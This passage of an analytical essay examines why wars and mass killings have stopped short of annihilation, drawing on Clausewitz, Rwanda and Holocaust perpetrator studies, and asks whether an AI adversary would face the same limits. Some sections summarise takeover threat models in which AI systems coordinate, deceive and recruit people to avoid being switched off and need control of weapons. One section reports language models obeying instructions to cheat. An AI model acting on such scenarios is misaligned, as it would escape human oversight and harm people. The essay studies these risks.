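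Replacing soldiers with machines could remove this limit on both sides of a war at once. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine rival states that have replaced their soldiers with drones programmed to retaliate whenever the other side crosses a line. Each retaliation sets off another, and leaders who want to reverse the process look weak. The machines keep fighting even as the people of each country die out. The story isn't evidence, but it illustrates how a war could approach annihilation without anyone wanting it, because there are no soldiers who could refuse to go on.

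Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a related argument about seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wanted to take over a state has so far needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems could do those people's jobs, and whoever controlled the systems could make them loyal to a single person. A very small group could therefore seize power, even in an established democracy. This argument assumes the group can make the AI do what it wants. If it can't, the AI that replaced soldiers who could refuse orders may become an adversary itself.

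Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without a coup. They argue that states, economies and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. They expect AI to reduce that need, because firms and governments that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't. They conclude that institutions will drift away from what people want, each making the others worse, until people may struggle to get even food and shelter.

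The best evidence offered for this view comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tax their citizens lightly. Their governments tend to be less responsive to their people. This is a good reason to think that a government's dependence on its people matters, but rentier states still need soldiers and officials, so they show only what happens when that dependence is weaker. Neglecting people is also much less extreme than killing them.

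An AI adversary would be fighting for its own goals, not a ruler's. Holden Karnofsky considers this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems are no more capable than people, and bases his case on their numbers. Because developing such a system takes much more computing power than running it, the computing power that produced the first human-level system could, on the estimates he uses, run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and buy hardware to run more copies. He concludes that they could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it.

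Karnofsky assumes the AIs would coordinate. La Boétie's question applies here too, since it is not obvious why hundreds of millions of agents would all go along with a war. Copies of one system would probably be more alike than conscripts are, which makes a split less likely, but copies with different tasks and information might still disagree.

In his scenario, the AIs also have some human help, at least at first. They recruit people through deception, threats or promises, and these people rent servers and property where the AIs are safe from being switched off. During that period, people could still hinder the AIs a great deal by refusing to help. Later, on his account, the AIs would have their own factories and military equipment.

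Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares leave the least room for refusal, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Like Goldstein, they start from an AI with unintended goals that competes with people for resources. But their AI is far more intelligent than people and can build the machines and power supplies it needs. It would then have no use for people and no reason to leave them the resources they live on, so everyone would die. The claim that it could build what it needs matters most here, because people could refuse to work for an AI that still needed them to run its mines, power stations and chip factories, just as they can refuse to work for a human government. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models this dependence formally as a matter of degree.

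### Whether rulers can force people to go on

The main objection to the consent theory is that rulers can compel cooperation, so refusal was never a strong check on them. In January 1918, nine months before the naval mutiny, several hundred thousand workers in Berlin, many from arms factories, went on strike for peace. The army took over major factories and sent many strikers to the front. The strike collapsed in about a week, and the war continued.

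La Boétie's own description of tyranny supports the objection. Five or six people advise the tyrant and share in the plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and these maintain six thousand more, whom they put in charge of provinces and public money. Millions end up with some stake in the regime. The tyrant uses some of his subjects to control the others, so he does not need most of them to like him.

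Compulsion also works because refusing alone is dangerous. Suppose an army of 100,000 has enough military police to arrest 2,000 men. If 1,000 soldiers refuse to fight, they can all expect arrest, so hardly anyone will want to join them. If 50,000 refuse, each faces only a 4 per cent chance of arrest, which may be lower than the chance of dying at the front. Soldiers who would all prefer to stop may therefore keep fighting for years, then stop almost at once when they see that others have. A government can delay this by keeping people from learning what others think. Arendt similarly argues that terror works best when people are isolated and anyone they meet might be an informer.

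Hume would reply that the military police have to be willing to make the arrests. He would be right that a ruler who uses compulsion still needs some people's support, but compulsion greatly reduces how many, and it is much easier to keep six thousand people content than six million. Arendt accepts that a tyrant's helpers may be rather few.

Syria shows both the strength and the limits of compulsion. In 2013, Berkowitz listed Syria and Bahrain as countries whose governments had survived uprisings through unrestrained violence. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, when much of his army stopped fighting during a rebel offensive that lasted less than two weeks. By then hundreds of thousands of people had died. Assad needed other people to fight for him, but for years Iranian-backed militias and the Russian air force had made up for the Syrians who would not.

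The objection therefore makes a convincing case that refusal is slow and unreliable, but it does not show that a ruler could do without people altogether. If the objection is right that refusal has rarely limited human wars, then something else has usually kept them short of annihilation. In that case, the fact that an AI adversary needed nobody's consent would remove less of the restraint on war than Arendt feared.

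### Evidence that would help decide

The order of events is probably the most useful evidence. The German sailors refused to sail after their government had asked for an armistice, so their mutiny may have been a result of defeat as much as a cause of it. Mutinies in armies that could still have held their ground would be much better evidence for the consent theory. If armies almost never refuse until they have lost, refusal doesn't explain much about why wars end.

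If compulsion is enough to keep soldiers fighting, armies that shoot deserters should also endure losses that would break more lenient ones. If compulsion isn't enough, harsh and lenient armies should give way at similar levels of loss, and governments should be making concessions to their soldiers and workers as losses rise. Mass killing is a more direct test, because the consent theory explains little about why wars end short of annihilation if rulers can easily find enough willing killers.

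Comparing governments that depend on their own people to different degrees would give the most relevant evidence about an AI adversary. If the need for popular consent is an important limit on war, governments that fight with foreign troops, mercenaries or oil money should fight longer and kill more civilians than similar governments that rely on conscripts and taxes. The same should become true of governments with highly automated armies.

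## The view that supply, distance and dispersal limit conquest

On this view, wars end short of annihilation because attackers exhaust their strength before they can destroy all their enemies. An army needs food, ammunition and replacements, and it has to move them further as it advances. An attacker may therefore come to a halt halfway across the country it is invading, even if it has no reason to negotiate a settlement and its soldiers obey every order.

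### The culminating point

In the classic account, *On War*, Clausewitz argued that an attack usually loses strength as it succeeds, for several reasons that build on one another.

An invader starts leaving troops behind as soon as it crosses the border. It controls only the ground it occupies, so it needs garrisons in the large towns and posts along the roads. Each enemy fortress near its supply route ties down a force at least twice the size of the fortress's own garrison, and half of that garrison may be people who had previously taken no part in the war.

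The supply line also gets longer and harder to protect. In enemy country it can be attacked from any side, and even a small raid on a long, thinly guarded road is likely to have some effect. Replacements take longer to arrive, while battle and sickness keep reducing the army. Clausewitz compared an army in this position to a lamp whose oil sinks further and further from the flame.

Meanwhile the defender falls back towards its own depots and reserves. The danger may rouse its people to greater efforts, just as the winning side begins to relax. Other states may come to its aid. Clausewitz thought this more likely when the defender is small, because protectors step in once its existence is at stake. The allies of a large state, he thought, tend to desert it when it starts losing.

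Suppose an invader sets out with 100,000 men against 60,000. By the halfway point, garrisons, battle and sickness have reduced the invading army to 70,000, while the defender has replaced most of its losses with recruits and still has 55,000. If both armies shrink by the same numbers in the second half of the advance, the invader will arrive with 40,000 men and face 50,000. The two armies will be equal about four fifths of the way. This is roughly the culminating point, after which an attacker who keeps advancing is weaker than the defender.

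Clausewitz thought some attacks succeed before they reach the culminating point. An invader also gains from captured depots and provinces, and the enemy may lose heart. In several of Napoleon's campaigns, his superiority lasted until the other side collapsed. But Clausewitz thought most attacks lead only to a position that the attacker can just about hold while it waits for peace. By then it has used up part of its army to take territory that it can use in the negotiations. In terms of the bargaining theory, the culminating point lowers what an attacker can expect from fighting on, which gives it a reason to settle.

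Commanders often misjudge when to stop an attack, because they have to guess whether the enemy will collapse or fight harder. An advancing army also finds it easier to continue than to stop. An invader that goes too far has to defend itself deep inside a hostile country, without prepared positions or popular support, and Clausewitz observed that the counterattack is usually much heavier than the original attack. He added that most generals prefer to stop too early, so the fear of overreaching probably limits more wars than overreaching itself.

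### How strength falls with distance

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding presented a simple model in which a state's usable power declines with distance from home. He called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient.

Suppose A has a strength of 100 at home and B has 80. They are 1,000 km apart, and each loses 0.05 points of strength for every kilometre its forces travel.

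| Distance from A's home | A's strength there | B's strength there | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 100 | 30 | A |
| 500 km | 75 | 55 | A |
| 700 km | 65 | 65 | Neither |
| 1,000 km (B's home) | 50 | 80 | B |

A, the stronger power, prevails up to 700 km from home, which is past the midpoint. It still can't conquer B, because its lead of 20 is smaller than the 50 it loses on the way. In general, A can beat B on B's own territory only if A's lead is greater than the gradient multiplied by the distance between them.

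If better transport lowered the gradient to 0.025, A would prevail up to 900 km from home, and below 0.02 it would prevail everywhere. Even at the original gradient, A would win at B's home if it could assemble its full strength at a forward base less than 400 km away.

Boulding himself thought the gradient was becoming less important, because armies were cheaper to transport and missiles and aircraft could strike from much further away. Kieran Webb argued in 2007 that distance still matters, because air power has not replaced ground forces stationed near the fighting. Both may be right, because they have different uses of force in mind.

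### Napoleon in Russia, 1812

Napoleon crossed into Russia in June 1812 with about 422,000 men, according to Library of War's *Napoleon's Russian Campaign*, and by December only 70,000 to 100,000 of them were still organised soldiers. Historians give different counts, partly because only some include reinforcements, but they agree that he lost most of his army.

Napoleon's army suffered much of its loss in Russia before the winter. The French engineer Charles Minard's chart of the campaign shows only 100,000 men reaching Moscow. Some of the others were guarding the route or the flanks, as Clausewitz's account would suggest, but far more had died, fallen ill or deserted.

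Figures in *The Economics and Logistics of Horse-drawn Armies* (Davie, 2021) help to explain this. Georg Kankrin, the Russian army's chief supply officer, estimated that a corps of 30,000 could live off the land for a day or two where there were at least 35 people per square kilometre, since populated areas have stores of food. In 1820 Germany had about 35 and Russia had 14, so a corps in Russia would have had to forage over about two and a half times the area.

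Napoleon's army also had unusually many horses, about one for every four men instead of the more typical one for every seven. Davie allows 2 kg of food a day for a man and 20 kg of fodder for a horse, so 30,000 of Napoleon's men and their horses would have needed about 210 tonnes a day, compared with 146 tonnes at the more typical ratio. At that rate the whole army needed nearly 3,000 tonnes a day, enough to fill about 2,500 of the bread wagons that the British army used in the 1790s.

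Napoleon brought wagons into Russia, but The Other Side of History (2025) reports that the military historian Martin van Creveld considered them too heavy for the roads and saw this as one of the main reasons for the disaster. The army had to forage instead, and the Russians then forced it to retreat along the road it had stripped of food on the way in.

In *Supplying War* (1977), van Creveld argued that armies before the late nineteenth century could usually feed themselves from the country as long as they kept moving. John Lynn objected in *Feeding Mars* (1993) that local mills and ovens could produce only enough for the local population, so armies depended on stores more than van Creveld allowed. Davie sees some merit in both positions but puts more weight on the army's size relative to what the area could support. A century before Napoleon, Charles XII of Sweden could march up to 1,500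 km in a season through thinly populated country because his army was small enough to live off the land.

Davie's reading suggests a dilemma for anyone invading a large, poor country. A small army could cross Russia but risked defeat, as when Peter the Great destroyed Charles XII's army at Poltava in 1709. Russia could not feed an army large enough to hold it.

### Germany in the Soviet Union, 1941

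Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* describes how railways and motor vehicles changed the problem of supplying armies without solving it. In the war of 1870–71, Prussian infantrymen fired an average of 56 rounds each, fewer than the army had carried with it at the start. By 1914 armies needed a constant flow of shells and spare parts, and later of fuel. The Germans who invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 took most of their food from the countryside, but they could not forage for shells, spare parts or fuel.

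More than three million men took part in the invasion. According to Weapons and Warfare, each of the three army groups relied on one railway line and far too few trucks for its supplies. German planners expected supply to hold up for about 300 miles and then fall off quickly, according to *World War II*, a popular history page on wartime logistics. Moscow was about 600 miles from the border.

Van Creveld thought the northern army group had its best chance of taking Leningrad in mid-July. But its tanks had to wait for supplies to arrive by road, as Weapons and Warfare's *1941 USSR's railway system* recounts, and the chance passed. Soviet resistance stiffened, partisans attacked the supply lines, and heavy rain in August turned the roads to mud.

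Some historians think supply explains less than this. *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, a discussion on a military history forum, quotes Stolfi's argument that German engineers had converted the Soviet railway to the German gauge as far as Smolensk by the end of July. He thought this was enough to support an attack on Moscow before mid-August, but Hitler sent much of the armour north and south instead. If Stolfi is right, Hitler's decision saved Moscow that summer, and supply became decisive only later.

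Davie's *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War* also disputes the description of the Soviet railways as poor, which Van Creveld and others gave. Before the war they carried almost as much freight as American ones, which makes it harder to blame the German failure on a backward network. But this finding fits Clausewitz's account rather well, because a good railway most helps the side that still runs it, and the Soviet government used its own to bring up reserves and move factories east.

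In December a Soviet counterattack drove the Germans back from Moscow. Even if they had taken the city in August, the war might not have ended. Napoleon held Moscow for five weeks, and the Tsar never answered his offers of peace.

### The advance on Kyiv, 2022

Distance is only a rough guide to how hard an army is to supply. Kyiv is about 90 km from the border with Belarus, but the Russian force that set out for it in February 2022 never got into the city. A column of vehicles some 60 km long stalled to the north, short of fuel and food, while small Ukrainian units attacked it. Russia withdrew from the area after about five weeks. Bad planning seems to have caused much of the failure, because the Russian government had apparently expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. Even a short supply line can fail if the defender keeps fighting and the attacker has not prepared for that.

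Russia continued to hit Kyiv with missiles and drones long after its army had left.

### Killing people without occupying their country

Supply and distance limit occupation much more than they limit killing. An attacker may only have to reach people once to kill them, but to govern them it has to keep forces among them and supply those forces every day.

The German army never took Leningrad, but it surrounded the city for more than two years, and at least several hundred thousand inhabitants died, mostly from hunger. Bombing needs far fewer troops on the ground than a siege does. The aircraft that destroyed Hiroshima flew from Tinian, an island about 2,500 km away, and Japan surrendered before the United States began the enormous invasion it was preparing. Distance still mattered, because American forces first had to capture Tinian, but an intercontinental missile doesn't need a base so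 close to its target.

Disease depends least on supply, because its victims carry it to new places. In the sixteenth century, smallpox probably reached parts of the Americas before any Spanish soldier did.

Shortage can even make an army deadlier to civilians. An army that lives off the countryside eats food that the people there need, and the German invaders of 1941 planned for millions of Soviet citizens to starve as a result. The supply view therefore explains well why conquests stop, but it is much weaker at explaining why the conquered survive. When states could have killed enemy populations from a distance and did not, something other than supply must have restrained them.

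An AI adversary would probably escape some of Clausewitz's causes of weakness, because machines don't catch typhus or relax after a victory. But a robot army would need power, ammunition and spare parts, so its supply problem would be more like Germany's in 1941 than Napoleon's. It would also still need something like garrisons to hold a hostile country.

Software, by contrast, can cross a continent in a few hours at most and lose nothing on the way, provided there is suitable hardware at the other end. An AI already running on computers in every country would have little distance to cross to sabotage a power grid. In Boulding's terms, its gradient could be close to zero for cyberattacks but still steep for robots.

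### Whether an AI could reach everyone

Dispersal limits killing as well as occupation. People live almost everywhere, including on remote islands and in the Arctic, so an attacker that wanted to kill everyone would have to reach even the last few thousand.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND Corporation, 2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. Vermeer explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, however many people it killed.

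They looked at three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** They concluded that even the use of all the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population. There are too few weapons to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the farmland, and they expect that some people would also live through the nuclear winter.
- **Pathogens.** They judged a deliberately caused pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the attacker would have to reach them some other way.
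- **Climate.** Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, in their view, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. A deliberate and hidden industrial effort to heat the planet much further might.

Dispersal matters because a small fraction of survivors could be enough to revive the species. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, when a few thousand could be enough. To reduce eight billion people to 4,000, an attacker would have to kill all but one in every two million.

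Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. That is fair, but the original hypothesis held up rather poorly in the exercise, since two of the three threats could in principle kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of research on possible causes, concludes with similar caution that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out.

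The RAND team also concluded that an AI would need all of four capabilities to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough. And it would have to keep operating without people, because killing the survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

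The last two conflict. As in Karnofsky's scenario, the AI would depend on people at first and have to do without them later, so the plan could fail early if they found out what their help was for.

The requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective looks too strict. People have driven many species to extinction unintentionally, by clearing their habitat, and the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would kill people in much the same way. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is believable for the three it studied. But that doesn't show that extinction always requires such an objective, and a system much more capable than people might also find methods the team did not consider.

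### If the AI had already won

Critics reply that the study tested the wrong thing, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone to take control. German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army gave up the same day. An AI that had taken control of the world by similar means could then kill the population by any method, with no deadline.

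Later events in the Netherlands give this reply some support, because control of the country let the occupiers find people whom bombing would have missed. Over the following years they deported and murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, using population registers and railways that Dutch staff still ran.

Dispersal would protect people from a sudden attack, but it might gain them only a few generations against an enemy that kept searching for them. Suppose 800,000 people survived a catastrophe in scattered groups, and machines then found and killed 5 per cent of those remaining each year. If no children were born, the number would fall below 4,000 after a little over a century. If births exceeded other deaths by 3 per cent a year, it would take about 240 years. The survivors would escape extinction only if they multiplied faster than the machines could find them.

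The reply is weak because it assumes the AI has already won. Taking control of billions of people is a form of occupation, which supply and distance make difficult. The Dutch commander surrendered partly because he expected most of his compatriots to live. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would not have that reason to surrender, so the AI would have to hide its aim or be strong enough to occupy their countries by force. The AI would also have to keep its machines running for as long as the search lasted.

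The reply therefore refutes the argument from dispersal, but an AI would still have to meet three of RAND's four requirements: physical control, successful deception or overwhelming force, and the ability to do without people. An AI that met them would not need to hurry. Until then, the limits that stopped Napoleon could still slow its robots, though they would do much less to stop a missile or a disease.

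## How many willing killers mass killing needs

A conqueror can reach the people of a defeated country but has always needed others to kill them. The evidence suggests that the organisers of mass killing have seldom run short of willing killers, so a shortage of them probably does little to explain why the defeated usually survive. The organisers have had more trouble with officials and allied governments that would not cooperate.

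### A battalion that could refuse

On 13 July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp received orders for Reserve Police Battalion 101 to round up the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland, and shoot everyone except the men fit for work. The battalion belonged to the Order Police, Germany's regular uniformed police, whose battalions had about 500 men each, according to Browning (1991). Most of Battalion 101's men were middle-aged, working-class and from Hamburg. Trapp wept over the order and offered to excuse anyone who did not want to take part. Publishers Weekly's review of *Ordinary Men* reports that only a dozen accepted. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

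More men dropped out once the shooting had begun, and others hid or kept busy elsewhere. Even so, Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers. That is 50 to 100 men. Over sixteen months the battalion took part in shooting some 38,000 people and put about 45,000 more on trains to the extermination camp at Treblinka.

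Fear of punishment explains little of this. Kitterman (1988), in *Those Who Said "No!"*, describes a common wartime belief that anyone who refused such an order risked his life or his family's safety. But Trapp's men had their commander's word that they could step aside. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, concludes from research on more than a century of mass killings that only a small minority of perpetrators seem to have killed reluctantly under threat of death.

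Browning puts more weight on careerism and peer pressure. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and risked looking weak in front of them. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, argued instead in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that ordinary Germans had absorbed an "eliminationist" antisemitism, so the men killed because they thought it was right. In *Worse Than War* (2009), he writes that he had treated the perpetrators as human beings who had views about what they were doing and made decisions about how to act. This is a fair point, since an explanation based on group pressure can make it sound as if the men had no opinion about Jews.

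Goldhagen's claim that this belief was both necessary and sufficient for the Holocaust is much harder to defend. Most of the guards at Treblinka were non-German auxiliaries, many of them former Soviet prisoners of war, who had not grown up with German antisemitism. Leader Maynard takes a position between the two. He thinks that ideology matters but that the important ideas are fairly conventional ones about security, which extremists stretch until unarmed civilians look like dangerous criminals.

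On either account, Germany had more than enough killers, so the dispute matters most for predictions about other countries. If Browning is right, an organiser could find killers in almost any police force, rather than needing, as Goldhagen's account implies, a society that already hated the victims.

### The strain of shooting

Many of Trapp's men came back from Józefów badly shaken, and their superiors changed their work. In several later massacres, auxiliaries did much of the shooting. The battalion spent more time clearing ghettos and loading people onto trains. The men found this easier, though they knew roughly what happened to those people.

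The SS, which ran the extermination programme, had met the same problem a year earlier in the occupied Soviet Union. In August 1941 its leader, Heinrich Himmler, watched a shooting near Minsk, and one of his commanders told him afterwards how the shootings were affecting the men who carried them out. Himmler asked for a method that would be easier on these men, and before the end of the year SS units were killing people with exhaust fumes in sealed vans.

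This is the best evidence that reluctance to kill affected the Holocaust. But the SS also wanted speed and secrecy, and German officials had been gassing disabled patients since 1940, so the SS had a method to copy. Shooting also continued on an enormous scale and killed well over a million Jews in all. The strain on the killers seems to have affected the SS's methods much more than the number of people it murdered.

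### Counting the killers in Rwanda

In April 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government began a campaign to exterminate the country's Tutsi minority. McDoom (2020), in *Contested Counting*, estimates that between 491,000 and 522,000 Tutsi died over the next three and a half months, nearly two thirds of those in the country. He subtracts his estimate of the survivors from his estimate of the Tutsi population before the campaign. Published estimates of the dead range from about 200,000 to more than a million.

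Estimates of the number of killers used to vary even more widely. Some Rwandan officials spoke of three million, which would have been every Hutu adult. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, tried to replace guesses with a calculation. He interviewed 210 convicted prisoners who had confessed, and asked how many people had joined their attack and where those people came from. He counted anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, whether or not that person struck a blow.

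On average, an attack involved 22 people from one cellule, the smallest administrative unit in Rwanda. Genocide took place in about 5,850 of these units, which gives nearly 129,000 attackers. Straus raised the 22 to between 30 and 35 because the groups changed from day to day, and added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen. After reducing the total slightly for areas with few attacks, he estimated that there were 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14 to 17 per cent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. The weakest step is the allowance for changing groups, which he had no systematic way to calculate.

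Later work with court records gives a similar answer. Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, matched records from about 1.6 million trials in the local courts that Rwanda set up after the genocide. They estimate that these courts found between 229,000 and 234,000 people guilty of a violent offence. The courts convicted some innocent people and acquitted some guilty ones, but the agreement between two such different methods is reassuring.

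Sources disagree on McDoom's own count. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues give it as 423,000, while Science News reports his estimate as about 200,000 men who killed or seriously injured someone. According to the summary of McDoom (2020), *Why Some Killed and Others Did Not*, one in five Hutu men committed an act of violence. There were about 1.26 million Hutu men aged 18 to 54, so one in five would be roughly 250,000, which is closer to the lower figure. The higher figure may include other kinds of participation.

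### Whether a few killers are enough

These counts show how many people took part, which may be far more than were needed to carry out the genocide. Mueller (2000), in *The Banality of “Ethnic War”*, argues that 50,000 committed killers, about 2 per cent of Hutu males over the age of thirteen, would have been enough. If each had killed one person a week for 100 days, more than 700,000 people would have died.

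Before Straus made his estimate, Mueller thought 200,000 participants was a rather high figure, even including people who only manned roadblocks or pointed out where Tutsi lived. Straus excluded such people and still estimated about 200,000, so Mueller probably underestimated how many took part, but this doesn't affect his arithmetic about how many were needed.

Straus also thinks a small minority did most of the killing. The prisoners he interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. As an illustration, he supposes that 180,000 perpetrators killed at that rate and another 20,000 were soldiers, militiamen or unusually zealous killers. If 500,000 people died, those 20,000, a tenth of the perpetrators, did three quarters of the killing, about 19 victims each. The prisoners had an obvious reason to underreport their killings, and underreporting would make the killing look more concentrated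 than it was.

The court records show less concentration, as 11 per cent of violent offenders accounted for 25 per cent of violent crimes. But these figures count crimes rather than deaths, and one man who threw grenades into a crowded church could have killed more people than dozens of men convicted of several assaults each. Many of the worst killers had also died or fled before the trials.

A small core can also recruit others. Rogall, an economist, finds that each additional member of an armed group in Rwanda brought in 7.3 more civilian perpetrators. This suggests that the number of killers depended much more on who came to organise them than on how many people were already willing to kill.

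The wars in Croatia and Bosnia show that mass killing can go ahead even when most people refuse to take part. In the early 1990s, only about half of Serbian reservists obeyed orders to report for duty, and in Belgrade only 15 per cent did. At least 150,000 young men emigrated or went into hiding. One city expected 2,000 to 3,000 "volunteers" and got two. These refusals damaged the Serbian army. Mueller reports that politicians turned instead to street gangs, football hooligans and criminals whom they released from prison. These men, who enjoyed the violence, took over towns, drove out or murdered members of other ethnic groups, and often robbed people from their own.

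Valentino (2004) argues more generally in *Final Solutions* that mass killing usually starts with a small group of powerful leaders who see it as a way to achieve their most important aims or deal with threats, and that they can often carry it out without active support from the rest of society. He defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Leader Maynard says that mass killing generally needs the support or acquiescence of large parts of society for months or years. These positions are closer than they seem, because people who try to ignore the killing are acquiescing to it.

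In an exchange with Mueller (2001), Anna Simons objects that he ignores earlier killings in both countries and so can't explain why the thugs chose the victims they did. This is a good objection to his account of what caused the violence, but a much weaker one to his claim that a few people were enough to carry it out.

### Victims per killer

The number of victims per perpetrator is a rough measure of how many people took part in a mass killing. The table's figure for Treblinka is based on 870,000 victims and a staff of about 30 Germans and 120 guards. Some estimates of the number of victims are higher.

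| Killing | Who is counted | Number | Victims per person counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Everyone who joined an attack, from Straus | 175,000–210,000 | 2.3–3.0 |
| Rwanda | People guilty of violence, from Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues | 229,000–234,000 | 2.1–2.3 |
| Rwanda | Committed killers, from Mueller | 50,000 | about 10 |
| Treblinka | Germans and guards at the camp | about 150 | about 5,800 |
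| Treblinka | The same, plus police who filled the trains | about 10,000 | about 90 |

Several hundred Jewish prisoners at a time were also forced to empty the gas chambers and dispose of the bodies. The SS murdered nearly all of them too. The table does not count them as staff because they were victims, but the 150 staff could not have run the camp without their forced labour.

The last row is only an estimate. Battalion 101 put about 45,000 people on trains to Treblinka with 500 men, or 90 people for each man. If other units needed men at the same rate, it took nearly 10,000 policemen to fill all the trains. That number is too high because the battalion spent part of its time on other work, but it also leaves out the railwaymen who ran the trains, the clerks who planned the deportations, and the auxiliaries and local police who helped clear the ghettos. If there were as many of these people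 as policemen, the ratio falls to about 45 people deported for each person involved. The figure for the camp alone therefore understates how many people the killing needed by a factor of more than a hundred.

Human Rights Watch (1999) warns that no simple formula links the number of killers in Rwanda to the number of victims, because one soldier with a machine gun may have killed hundreds of people, while a whole group with clubs killed one.

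The table shows one killer for every two or three victims with machetes and one for every 5,800 with gas chambers. Much of this difference comes from how the organisers worked rather than the technology. Rwanda's ratio of victims to killers is low because the organisers drew in so many people, including many who killed nobody. By Mueller's arithmetic, a quarter as many people could have killed the same number of victims with the same weapons.

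Gas did the most to reduce the number of people who had to kill in person. Most of the other work remained, but the people doing it could tell themselves that they were only guarding a street or running a railway. Other weapons have let people contribute without knowing what they were contributing to. Twelve men crewed the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, killing at least 70,000 people. More than 100,000 others had worked on the bomb, and most of them did not know what they were making.

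### The claim that most soldiers do not fire

The belief that even soldiers can hardly bring themselves to kill owes a lot to S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he claimed that only 15 to 25 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War used their weapons in a typical engagement. He said he based this figure on group interviews with several hundred companies soon after they had fought, and he attributed the low rate partly to a deep reluctance to kill. If he was right, armies would be poorly suited to mass killing.

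Historians now distrust the figure. Roger Spiller examined Marshall's papers in the 1980s and found no sign that he had collected statistics on who fired, and an officer who went with him to many of the interviews could not remember him asking about it. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian officers filled in during the same war, and found that the officers were more inclined to complain that men fired too much than too little. A soldier may also hold his fire because he can't see anyone to shoot at or doesn't want to reveal his position.

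Leader Maynard still accepts a weaker claim, that soldiers often struggle to fire at an enemy and suffer afterwards if they do. This is plausible, but such feelings did little to protect the victims of Battalion 101. Many of its men found the shooting at Józefów horrible, but most of them went on killing.

### Machines in place of killers

A machine feels none of this distress. Researchers have begun to test whether it would also refuse less often than a person, though so far with lying rather than killing.

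In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people to report the result of a die roll and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the result themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine and told it only how far to favour profit over accuracy, so they didn't have to spell out a lie, and 12 to 16 per cent of them were honest.

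In further experiments, people wrote instructions for an agent that was either another person or a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents usually refused, while the language models usually obeyed. Explicitly telling a model not to cheat on that task reduced its compliance with instructions to cheat, but in most cases did not eliminate it.

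The first result may be as important as the second. Leaders have to decide on a mass killing before anyone can refuse to take part, and the experiment suggests that people find it easier to ask for something wrong when they can leave the details vague. German officials who wrote of "resettlement" probably used the same weakness.

The analogy is limited because the agents stood to gain or lose very little and nobody was hurt. The human agents also sat alone, while Trapp's men had their comrades watching, so the experiment probably overstates how often people refuse when the stakes are high. The models were several generations old by late 2026, and developers train models to refuse requests for violence much more firmly than requests to misreport a die. A government that built its own military system could leave that training out. Many weapons could not refuse anyway, because a guidance program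 does not understand what it is attacking.

Weapons that attack without a person approving each target have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, searches an area for enemy radars and dives into any it finds. By 2025, both armies in Ukraine were using drones that could steer themselves over the last stretch to a target if jamming cut the link to the pilot. Ukrainian units had also started using software that let a few drones coordinate an attack among themselves. A person still normally chose the target, and crews had to prepare the drones and bring them within range. These weapons therefore reduce the number of people involved in each strike, but not nearly to zero.

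Human organisers have usually found enough killers without such weapons, so an AI adversary would gain only a modest advantage from not needing human killers. It would gain more from not needing the modern equivalents of the railwaymen and clerks, whose cooperation organisers have sometimes failed to get.

### Where the killing failed

In March 1943 Bulgaria, a German ally, handed over more than 11,000 Jews from the Greek and Yugoslav territory it occupied. Nearly all of them died at Treblinka. The government had also agreed to deport Jews from Bulgaria itself, but members of parliament and bishops protested, and it backed down. Almost 50,000 people survived as a result. The staff of Treblinka could have murdered them in a couple of weeks, but Germany depended on Bulgarian police and officials to put them on the trains.

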